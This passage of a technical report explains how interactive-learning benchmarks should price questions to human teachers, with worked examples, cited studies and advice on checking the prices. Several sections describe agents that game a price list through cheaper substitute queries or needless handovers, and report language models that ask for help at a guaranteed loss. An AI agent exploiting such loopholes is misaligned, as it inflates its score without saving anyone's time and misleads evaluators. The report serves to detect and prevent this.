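Dividing a query's bits by the time it takes favours small, quick questions, while subtracting a penalty for time favours larger ones as long as the penalty is low. If the penalty were 0.04 bits per second instead of 0.02, the comparison would rank above the demonstration.

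### INQUIRE and its four prices

As an example, Fitzgerald and colleagues assigned a cost of 20 to a demonstration, 15 to a correction, 10 to a comparison and 5 to a thumbs label. They did not measure these costs. They tested the algorithm with an oracle in four simulated domains: estimating eight hidden numbers directly, controlling a simple mechanical system, landing a spacecraft and arranging a pizza. The mechanical system had eight unknown reward weights, and the spacecraft and pizza domains had four each.

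When all query types cost the same, the robot asked for corrections in the first 14 to 18 rounds of the estimation task, where demonstrations weren't available, and for comparisons after that. In the other three domains, it began with one demonstration and then asked almost entirely for comparisons. When the costs differed, it generally asked for more labels. It requested them at the start in the mechanical system, in the middle of the estimation task, and throughout the spacecraft landing.

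On average across the domains, INQUIRE, which chooses the type of query, learned the reward more accurately than robots that used a single type or one that always asked for three demonstrations and then comparisons. It also had the best average accuracy for the cost of its queries. Its advantage was clearest when the robot had to ask every question from the same starting position, where a second demonstration looks much like the first. However, the oracle answered without human error, and Fitzgerald and colleagues note that people's mistakes probably differ by query type.

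Dividing by the logarithm of the cost reduces the effect of price differences. A demonstration costs twice as much as a comparison, but the logarithm of 20 is only 1.3 times the logarithm of 10, so a demonstration needs to give only 1.3 times as many bits to be chosen. A label costs a quarter as much as a demonstration but needs to give more than half as many bits. If the algorithm had divided by the costs themselves, it would presumably have asked for even more labels.

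Changing the unit can also change the choice. If we measure the same costs in units five times as large, they become 4, 3, 2 and 1. The logarithm of 4 is twice that of 2, so a demonstration that gives 1.5 times as many bits as a comparison would be chosen with the original numbers but not with the new ones, although the teacher's work is the same. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so the formula would divide by zero for labels. Dividing by the cost itself avoids both problems. Agents can use any formula to choose their questions, but a benchmark should charge the cost rather than its logarithm.

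### A ranking that flips

Suppose two agents reach the same return, one with six comparisons and the other with three demonstrations. The one that used less of the teacher's time should rank first. If the price of a comparison is 1 unit and the price of a demonstration is r units, the first agent's total is 6 and the second's is 3r, so they tie when r is 2.

| Price ratio | Where it comes from | Six comparisons | Three demonstrations | Ranks first |
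|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A plain count | 6 | 3 | Demonstrations |
| 1.3 | Logarithms of the costs in *INQUIRE* | 6 | 3.9 | Demonstrations |
| 1.6 | Book summaries, one reading per answer | 6 | 4.8 | Demonstrations |
| 2 | Costs in *INQUIRE*, or bits from a perfect teacher | 6 | 6 | Tie |
| 2.8 | Book summaries, three comparisons per reading | 6 | 8.4 | Comparisons |
| 3.2 | Summaries of Reddit posts | 6 | 9.6 | Comparisons |

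The ratios of 1.6, 2.8 and 3.2 come from the timing studies by Wu and colleagues and by Scheurer and colleagues. All three are reasonable, but which agent ranks first depends on the ratio used. Even within the study of book summaries, the ranking depends on whether people read each passage once or three times.

The price ratio at which two agents tie is their *break-even ratio*. For agents with equal returns, it is

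break-even ratio = (extra comparisons by one agent) / (extra demonstrations by the other)

If one agent requests ten comparisons and one demonstration, and another requests four comparisons and three demonstrations, their queries cost the same in total when a demonstration is priced at 6 / 2 = 3 times a comparison. There is no break-even ratio if one agent earns at least as much as another with fewer comparisons and fewer demonstrations, because it ranks first at any positive prices.

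When returns differ, the break-even ratio also depends on how many points a comparison costs. Suppose an agent with three demonstrations earns 0.3 points more than an agent with six comparisons, and each comparison costs 0.1 points. The six comparisons cost 0.6 points, so the agent with demonstrations can spend up to 0.9 points on them, or 0.3 each, before it falls behind. The break-even ratio is then 3, up from 2 when returns are equal.

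### Recalculating prices and running again

Raghavendra and colleagues reported results for training language models on school mathematics and on following instructions, with a demonstration priced at 10, 5, 2, 1 and 0.2 times as much as a comparison. They had paid the language model GPT-4o's fees of about 0.23 cents per demonstration and 0.11 cents per comparison, a ratio of about 2. For human work, they cite 50 cents to a dollar per demonstration and 67 cents per comparison. They describe this as a ratio between 1 and 2, although dividing the figures gives 0.75 to 1.5.

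Demonstrations were a better use of the budget than comparisons only when it was small or when demonstrations cost much less. At most of the price ratios, it was best to buy some demonstrations first and then spend more on comparisons, so the main conclusion does not depend on any one price being right. In mathematics, spending less than 10% of the budget on initial demonstrations improved results by 15 to 20% over using comparisons alone.

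Raghavendra and colleagues could apply new prices to finished training runs because they had fixed each mixture in advance. An agent that chooses its own queries needs a new run at each price.

Vats, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning*, show how much difference this makes. Their simulated robot packed 30 objects into bins. For each object, it could ask a person to teach it the skill, ask where the object should go, or hand the job over. Asking for a preference cost 20 and handing over a job cost 80. The researchers varied the price of a lesson and compared several planners by their total cost, which included penalties for failures:

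| Planner | Lesson costs 50 | Lesson costs 100 | Lesson costs 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| COIL, which plans lessons and preference questions together | 1,519 | 1,722 | 2,099 |
| C-ADL, which plans lessons but asks about preferences whenever it is unsure | 1,705 | 1,990 | 2,644 |
| A planner based on information gain | 2,403 | 3,839 | 2,528 |

The planner based on information gain did much worse than C-ADL at the two lower lesson prices but slightly better at the highest. At 50 and 100 it asked for a lesson on every object, while at 200 it asked for none and handed over all 30 jobs. Recalculating its total from the log at 100, with lessons repriced at 200, would have added 3,000 for the 30 lessons and made it look far worse than C-ADL. Its actual advantage of 116 at that price is small given how widely C-ADL's cost varied over the ten runs, but the switch from lessons to handovers is clear.

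COIL had the lowest average cost at all three prices, so its rank doesn't depend on which price is right. Vats and colleagues also tested COIL in a simpler grid world with 15 objects. As the price of a lesson rose from 50 to 200, COIL's average number of lessons fell from 4.4 to 0.4, and the number of jobs it handed over rose from 2.4 to 13.2.

### What to publish with a ranking

A benchmark should report each agent's return and, for each query type, the number of queries and the teacher's minutes. The main score can use the price ratios from the timing pilot, with the bits in a separate column.

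The designer should then repeat the ranking over a range of price ratios that includes the published timings and the spread found in the pilot. For the ratio between comparisons and demonstrations, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6 would be sensible values. This sweep varies the price of one query type relative to another, while YRC-Bench varies the overall price of help, and a ranking can depend on both. Four query types give three ratios to vary. Changing one ratio at a time, with the others at their pilot values, keeps the results readable but can miss reversals that happen only when two prices change together. The designer should give agents that adapt to prices the current prices at the start of each run, and rerun those agents at every ratio.

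For each pair of neighbours in the ranking, the designer should also report the break-even ratio, if there is one, so that readers can compare it with the times in their own workplace. Suppose the pilot finds that a demonstration takes three times as long as a comparison, and the middle half of the participants have ratios between 2.4 and 3.7. The agent with six comparisons then ranks above the agent with three demonstrations for most of these teachers, because the break-even ratio of 2 is below that range. A reader whose teachers must study a long document before each comparison might measure a ratio of 1.6, and should then choose the agent with three demonstrations. If the break-even ratio were instead 2.9, close to the middle of the pilot's range, the designer should report a tie.

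## Testing the prices on real agents and real teachers

A price list can match the pilot's timings and still fail in use. Agents may ignore the prices or get the same information at a lower price by asking for it in another form. The oracle may give better answers than any person would. A designer can test for these problems before publishing a ranking.

### Agents that ask at a guaranteed loss

The simplest test sets the price of a query above the most the agent could gain by asking. The delivery robot earns between 0 and 2 points for an on-time delivery. If it has one parcel and a demonstration costs 2.1 points, buying the demonstration leaves it with −0.1 points at best, less than the worst possible guess would earn, so a robot that still asks is not responding to the price.

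*Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering*, a November 2026 study by Jiahao You and colleagues, ran a similar test on seven open-weight language models (models that anyone can download). The models faced 2,291 multiple-choice questions under 54 combinations of expert accuracy, fixed fee and waiting penalty. At the highest waiting penalty, where asking always loses points, they still consulted the expert on 20.8% to 94.1% of trials, depending on the model.

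All seven models asked for help more often when they were less confident, but they hardly responded to the penalty for waiting or the quality of the help. Raising the penalty from 0 to 0.1 points should have reduced asking by 10 to 16 percentage points, but four of the models asked 12 to 14 percentage points more often. When asking carried no penalty, raising the expert's stated accuracy from 60% to 95% should have increased asking by at least 42 percentage points, but the rate changed by less than 6 in either direction.

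The seven models were fairly small and had their reasoning mode switched off, but the problem also appeared in a wider comparison of 46 models from nine developers. At the highest cost, 28 of the 46 clearly asked on more than 5% of questions, and 16 clearly asked on more than half.

A designer can spot this failure by plotting each agent's number of queries against the price. If the number barely falls as the price rises, the price is changing the agent's score but not its behaviour.

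### Need for help or skill with prices

An agent can score badly under stated prices because it needs a lot of help or because it is bad at weighing costs. You et al. separated the two by giving models only the two accuracies and the cost, with no question to answer. The models picked the higher-scoring action on only 58.5% to 69.0% of trials, while always asking or never asking would have been right on 50%. Yet the same models could nearly always tell which of two numbers was larger.

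The models chose correctly on 83.4% to 99.7% of trials when the researchers gave them both expected scores. But adding a table of scores to real science questions lowered the accuracy of the models' own answers, by 5.6 to 35.6 percentage points in one setting. Explaining the prices more fully in the prompt can therefore make an agent worse at the task itself.

Fine-tuning (further training on examples of the decision) reduced regret by 59% to 87%. Regret is the number of points lost by choosing the worse of the two options. But fine-tuning also made the models less consistent. The researchers set up groups of three price settings in which consulting was worth the same, so a model should have made the same choice in all three. The models chose inconsistently in 5% to 10% of groups before fine-tuning and in 11% to 31% afterwards. An agent tuned to a benchmark's price list may therefore do well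 on it without learning to make the same choice whenever consulting is worth the same.

Another remedy is to let an external rule decide instead of the model. In a separate task, eight models could answer trivia questions or pass them to a larger model. The researchers kept all the answers fixed and had the rule pick whichever source had the higher expected score. With a correct answer worth 1 point, this gained 0.180 to 0.273 points per question over the models' own choices. A cruder rule that used each model's average accuracy, instead of the model's confidence on each question, worked just as well.

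*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) derives a rule of this kind for an agent partway through a task. The agent should hand the task over when its own chance of success is below

q − γ/L + (T − t)κ/L

Here q is the helper's chance of success, γ is the price of help, L is the loss from failing, and κ is the penalty for each of the T − t steps the agent still has to take. If the helper succeeds 95% of the time, the price of help is 0.5 points and the loss from failing is 2, an agent with no steps left should ask whenever it is less than 70% sure. With ten steps left and a penalty of 0.02 points per step, the threshold rises to 80%.

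DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, estimated the thresholds that eight models use when nobody states the costs. GPT-5-mini tended to ask when its chance of being right was below about 53%, and GPT-5-nano when it was below about 91%. A model's size did not predict its threshold. The researchers then told two models that a mistake cost four times as much as asking, which makes 75% the right threshold:

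| Share of correct decisions | No costs stated | Costs stated | Costs stated, with more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 62.0% | 63.9% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 64.7% | 75.8% | 87.1% |

After fine-tuning on worked cost calculations, Qwen3.5-9B made the right decision almost every time when the prompt included an estimate of how predictable each case was, even on a kind of task it had not trained on. Without that estimate, the model made up a figure and its accuracy fell to about 84%, because it had learned to do the arithmetic but not to judge how much help it needed.

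A benchmark with stated prices should therefore publish two scores, one using the agent's own decisions about when to ask and one applying an external rule to the same agent at the same prices. The difference shows how many points the agent lost by handling prices badly. For single questions, the designer can calculate the second score from stored answers. A robot's later steps depend on what it has asked, so its second score requires new runs. The first score should determine the agent's rank if the agent will have to weigh costs by itself in real use. The second is the better guide if its operator will set the rule.

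### Prices that invite a swap

An agent that does respond to prices may look for cheaper substitutes for a query. Prices can rule this out if they meet a condition from research on the sale of data. *A Theory of Pricing Private Data* (2012) calls prices *arbitrage-free* if no query costs more than a set of other queries from which the buyer could work out its answer. Otherwise, buyers have to reason carefully to find the lowest price, and a benchmark would partly score agents on how well they do that.

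*Arbitrage-free Data Pricing* (Wu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a seller who charges 1,000 for a list of male customers, 1,000 for a list of female customers and 3,000 for the complete list. A buyer who noticed would buy the two separate lists for 2,000 instead.

Suppose the delivery robot's oracle gives *exact labels*, which report a route's true return as a number, at the label price of 10 seconds. Two exact labels show which of two routes is better, so a comparison is worth at most 20 seconds. Exact labels can also replace a demonstration. If an on-time delivery to the street door earns 2 points, the robot has found the right place, and if it earns 0, the customer wants the courtyard locker. If it earns 1, a second label on the street locker identifies the right place, because that route will earn either 2 or 0.

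Comparisons can also replace a label if the robot already knows the returns of some reference routes. Nine reference routes divide the range of returns into ten bands. Comparing a new route with the middle reference rules out half the bands, and repeating this on the remaining bands finds the right one in at most four comparisons. A rating from 1 to 10 should therefore be worth no more than four comparisons.

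| Query | Substitute | Price of the substitute | Price of the query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Two exact labels | 20 s | 20 s |
| Rating from 1 to 10 | Four comparisons with known routes | 80 s | 10 s |
| Ranking of four routes | Four exact labels | 40 s | 100 s, if priced as five comparisons |
| Demonstration | At most two exact labels | 20 s | 60 s |

In the last two rows, the query costs more than its substitute, so a sensible robot would never buy it. The benchmark would therefore not test how well agents use rankings or demonstrations.

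That isn't always a fault. A company that sells data loses revenue when buyers find a cheaper way to get the same information. But if a person really could replace a 60-second demonstration with two 10-second labels, the teacher would save 40 seconds, and the benchmark should reward the swap. A swap is harmful when it works only with an oracle, or when it lowers the charge without saving the teacher any time.

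### Why the swaps fail with people

Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, describe how to turn comparisons into approximate labels using a single reference item. A program repeats the same comparison many times and converts the share of wins into a difference in return. In the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1, a route that wins 73% of the time is worth 1 point more than the reference. The method relies on the teacher's mistakes, and Wang and colleagues prove that with an error-free teacher the best behaviour can be impossible to identify. With such a teacher, the robot needs several reference routes, as in the table.

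With a person, a hundred comparisons would take 2,000 seconds, compared with 10 for the label they replace, and would still leave a typical error of about 0.2 points. The repeated answers would also have to be independent. Wu, Jin and colleagues assume this for repeated purchases of data, but a person who has just chosen the street door will probably remember that choice and repeat it.

Swapping labels for a comparison is easy, but people's labels and comparisons often disagree. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, had people rate a language model's answers from 1 to 7 and, separately, compare them in pairs. For 58% of 500 pairs, the ratings implied a different result from the comparison. Some of this disagreement is noise. Identical ratings counted as "equal", which conflicted with a preference for either answer, and people's direct comparisons matched the majority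 view of three others only 62.7% of the time. But people also seemed to apply different standards, giving more weight to detail when they rated and to accuracy when they compared.

Different people also use a rating scale in different ways. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments, one annotator gave the highest or lowest of five scores 10% of the time and another 81% of the time. A 5 from the first probably means more than a 5 from the second, so a robot can't safely compare one teacher's label with another's. The annotators agreed more when they made comparisons.

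The limits in the table therefore help predict which queries agents will ignore when an oracle answers, but a designer shouldn't use them to price queries that people answer. A human comparison can be worth more than two human ratings, and the time a person takes to make it is still the better basis for its price.

### Bundled questions and handovers used as lessons

Some swaps work with people too, because they exploit how a benchmark counts questions. *StarBench* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) lets an agent ask one question before each battle in a role-playing game, and the answer stays in the agent's prompt for the whole battle. Under a restriction like this, the broadest question is the best one. *StarBench* limits this advantage by returning only a short answer.

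With a flat fee per question, the delivery robot could settle all 3 bits for one fee by asking, "Where does the customer want parcels, and how much do they mind waiting?" Charging for the teacher's time removes most of this advantage. But a combined question shouldn't cost more than its parts. *The Design of Arbitrage-Free Data Pricing Schemes* (2016) makes this a formal condition, since a buyer could otherwise buy the parts separately. A charge for time should meet this condition without adjustment, because questions that share one reading usually take less time together than apart.

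A handover can replace a demonstration and take less of the mentor's time. Suppose the routes to the four delivery points separate within the first three steps. A robot that calls the mentor for those steps and watches learns as much about the customer's wishes as it would from a full demonstration, and the parcel is already on its way. The handover takes 30 + 3 × 6 = 48 seconds of the mentor's time, compared with 60 for the demonstration. If the benchmark charges for all 48 seconds, the robot is credited with the 12 seconds it actually saves. If the benchmark charges 9 seconds per step, the total is only 27, which gives the robot a reason to call the mentor even on deliveries it could manage alone.

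The designer can find such loopholes by using the query log to divide what each agent paid by the time its teacher actually spent. The three-step handover above gives 27/48, or 0.56, while a ten-step handover at the same rate gives 1. If an agent's ratio is well below the others', its rank is partly due to a mistake in the price list. The designer can also run an agent built to look for cheap substitutes and see which types of query it never buys.

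### When people prefer the lower-scoring clip

Oracles usually pick whichever clip has the higher total reward, but people may not. In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) asked five volunteers to compare animated clips of a simulated robot arm opening a window. The total reward appeared above each clip as a guide for close calls. In comparisons like one the paper illustrates, most volunteers still preferred the clip with the lower total, because a movement that scores well can look clumsy or indirect. The paper doesn't report how often this happened.

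People may also judge short clips by regret rather than total reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites a finding by Knox and colleagues that regret better predicts people's choices between clips. For example, one clip might show the delivery robot driving straight towards the right door, and another might show it circling the car park. Neither includes the delivery, so both have a total reward of zero, and an ordinary oracle would call them equal. A person would choose the first, because the robot in the second is wasting time. A designer can get closer to people's answers by programming the oracle to compare regret, or by showing only complete episodes.

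*On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues) lists other things that simulated answers leave out, including tiredness, distraction, delays, misunderstandings and disagreement between people. It describes a case in which people watching a flat video couldn't judge depth, so the agent learned behaviour that only looked correct. A simulated oracle with access to the robot's true position would not produce this error.

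Kaufmann and colleagues point out that agents in the study by Christiano and colleagues sometimes learned better from people than from the oracle, probably because people gave credit for progress towards the goal. Testing with an error-free oracle could therefore make comparisons look less useful than they are.

### How an error-free oracle makes a query look too cheap

Testing with an oracle usually overstates the value of quick queries, especially reward labels. For a late delivery to the street door, where lateness subtracts either 0.2 or 1.8 points, an exact label gives 2.5 bits of information in 10 seconds, more than a perfect demonstration gives in 60. A thumbs up or down from a person who errs one time in ten gives 0.25 bits in the same 10 seconds, so the oracle overstates the label's information tenfold even if its price is correct.

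Errors can also change which kind of query is the better choice. Suppose the delivery robot wants to be at least 95% sure of each of the customer's two wishes about the delivery place. If people never make mistakes, it needs either two comparisons, which take 40 seconds in total, or one demonstration, which takes 60. Now suppose people get one comparison in ten wrong and one demonstration in twenty. One comparison leaves the robot only 90% sure of a wish, so it has to ask different people until one option is two answers ahead. That takes 2.44 comparisons per wish on average, or about 98 seconds for both wishes. A single demonstration is still enough, and at 60 seconds it is now much faster than the comparisons.

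The kind of mistake a teacher makes matters as well as the number. Cao and colleagues trained a simulated robot to press a button using comparisons from two kinds of unreliable teacher. When the mistakes were mostly on close calls, the robot succeeded 71.8% of the time. When the teacher answered a random 10% of comparisons wrongly, easy ones included, it succeeded 16.0% of the time, and at 15%, 2.3% of the time. The two tests used different learning methods, so the first figure isn't directly comparable with the others. Robots that started from a rough guess at the reward coped much better with the random mistakes. A benchmark with an error-free oracle would hide this difference between agents.

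Wrong answers already lower the agent's return, which is why a surcharge for errors looked like a mistake earlier. An error-free oracle removes that effect because it gives no wrong answers. The better remedy is to make the oracle err as often as people do and keep the prices unchanged. If the oracle has to stay error-free, each query should be priced at the time people would need to reach similar accuracy. In the example above, that would raise the price of a comparison from 20 seconds to about 49.

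### A small human trial

The designer can extend the timing pilot to measure how often people err. Sixteen people could each answer 12 queries of each of the four types. At the delivery robot's query times, this would take 36 minutes per person, or under ten hours in total, excluding training and breaks. The 192 answers per type would be enough to measure an error rate of 10% to within about 4 percentage points, or somewhat less precisely if some people are much more careless than others.

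The queries should come from the logs of agents that have already run on the benchmark. Random queries would be misleading, because a good agent asks about things that are hard to decide. As Ghosal and colleagues recommend, the participants answer for a customer whose wishes they know, but they don't see the returns. The practice round could follow *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, which gave participants feedback only on practice questions, set on different maps from the main task.

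A few queries should appear twice, some time apart, to show how often people contradict themselves. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that inconsistency varied gradually from person to person, with no separate group of unreliable annotators, so removing a few bad teachers is unlikely to solve the problem. The oracle should therefore simulate several teachers with different error rates.

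The designer then adds the measured errors to the oracle, with separate error rates for each query type and for easy and hard questions. After updating the prices with any new timings, the designer runs the agents again. If two agents swap places, the original ranking depended on assumptions about the teacher that don't hold for real teachers.

Shared disagreements need a different solution. If 60% of people prefer the lower-scoring of two clips, a majority vote of three people picks that clip 65% of the time, and a vote of eleven picks it 75% of the time. Paying for more answers therefore makes the mismatch worse, and no price can correct it. The designer should first check whether the true reward leaves out something people care about, such as smooth movement, and change the reward if it does. If people are misreading the clips, a better camera angle or clearer instructions may be enough.
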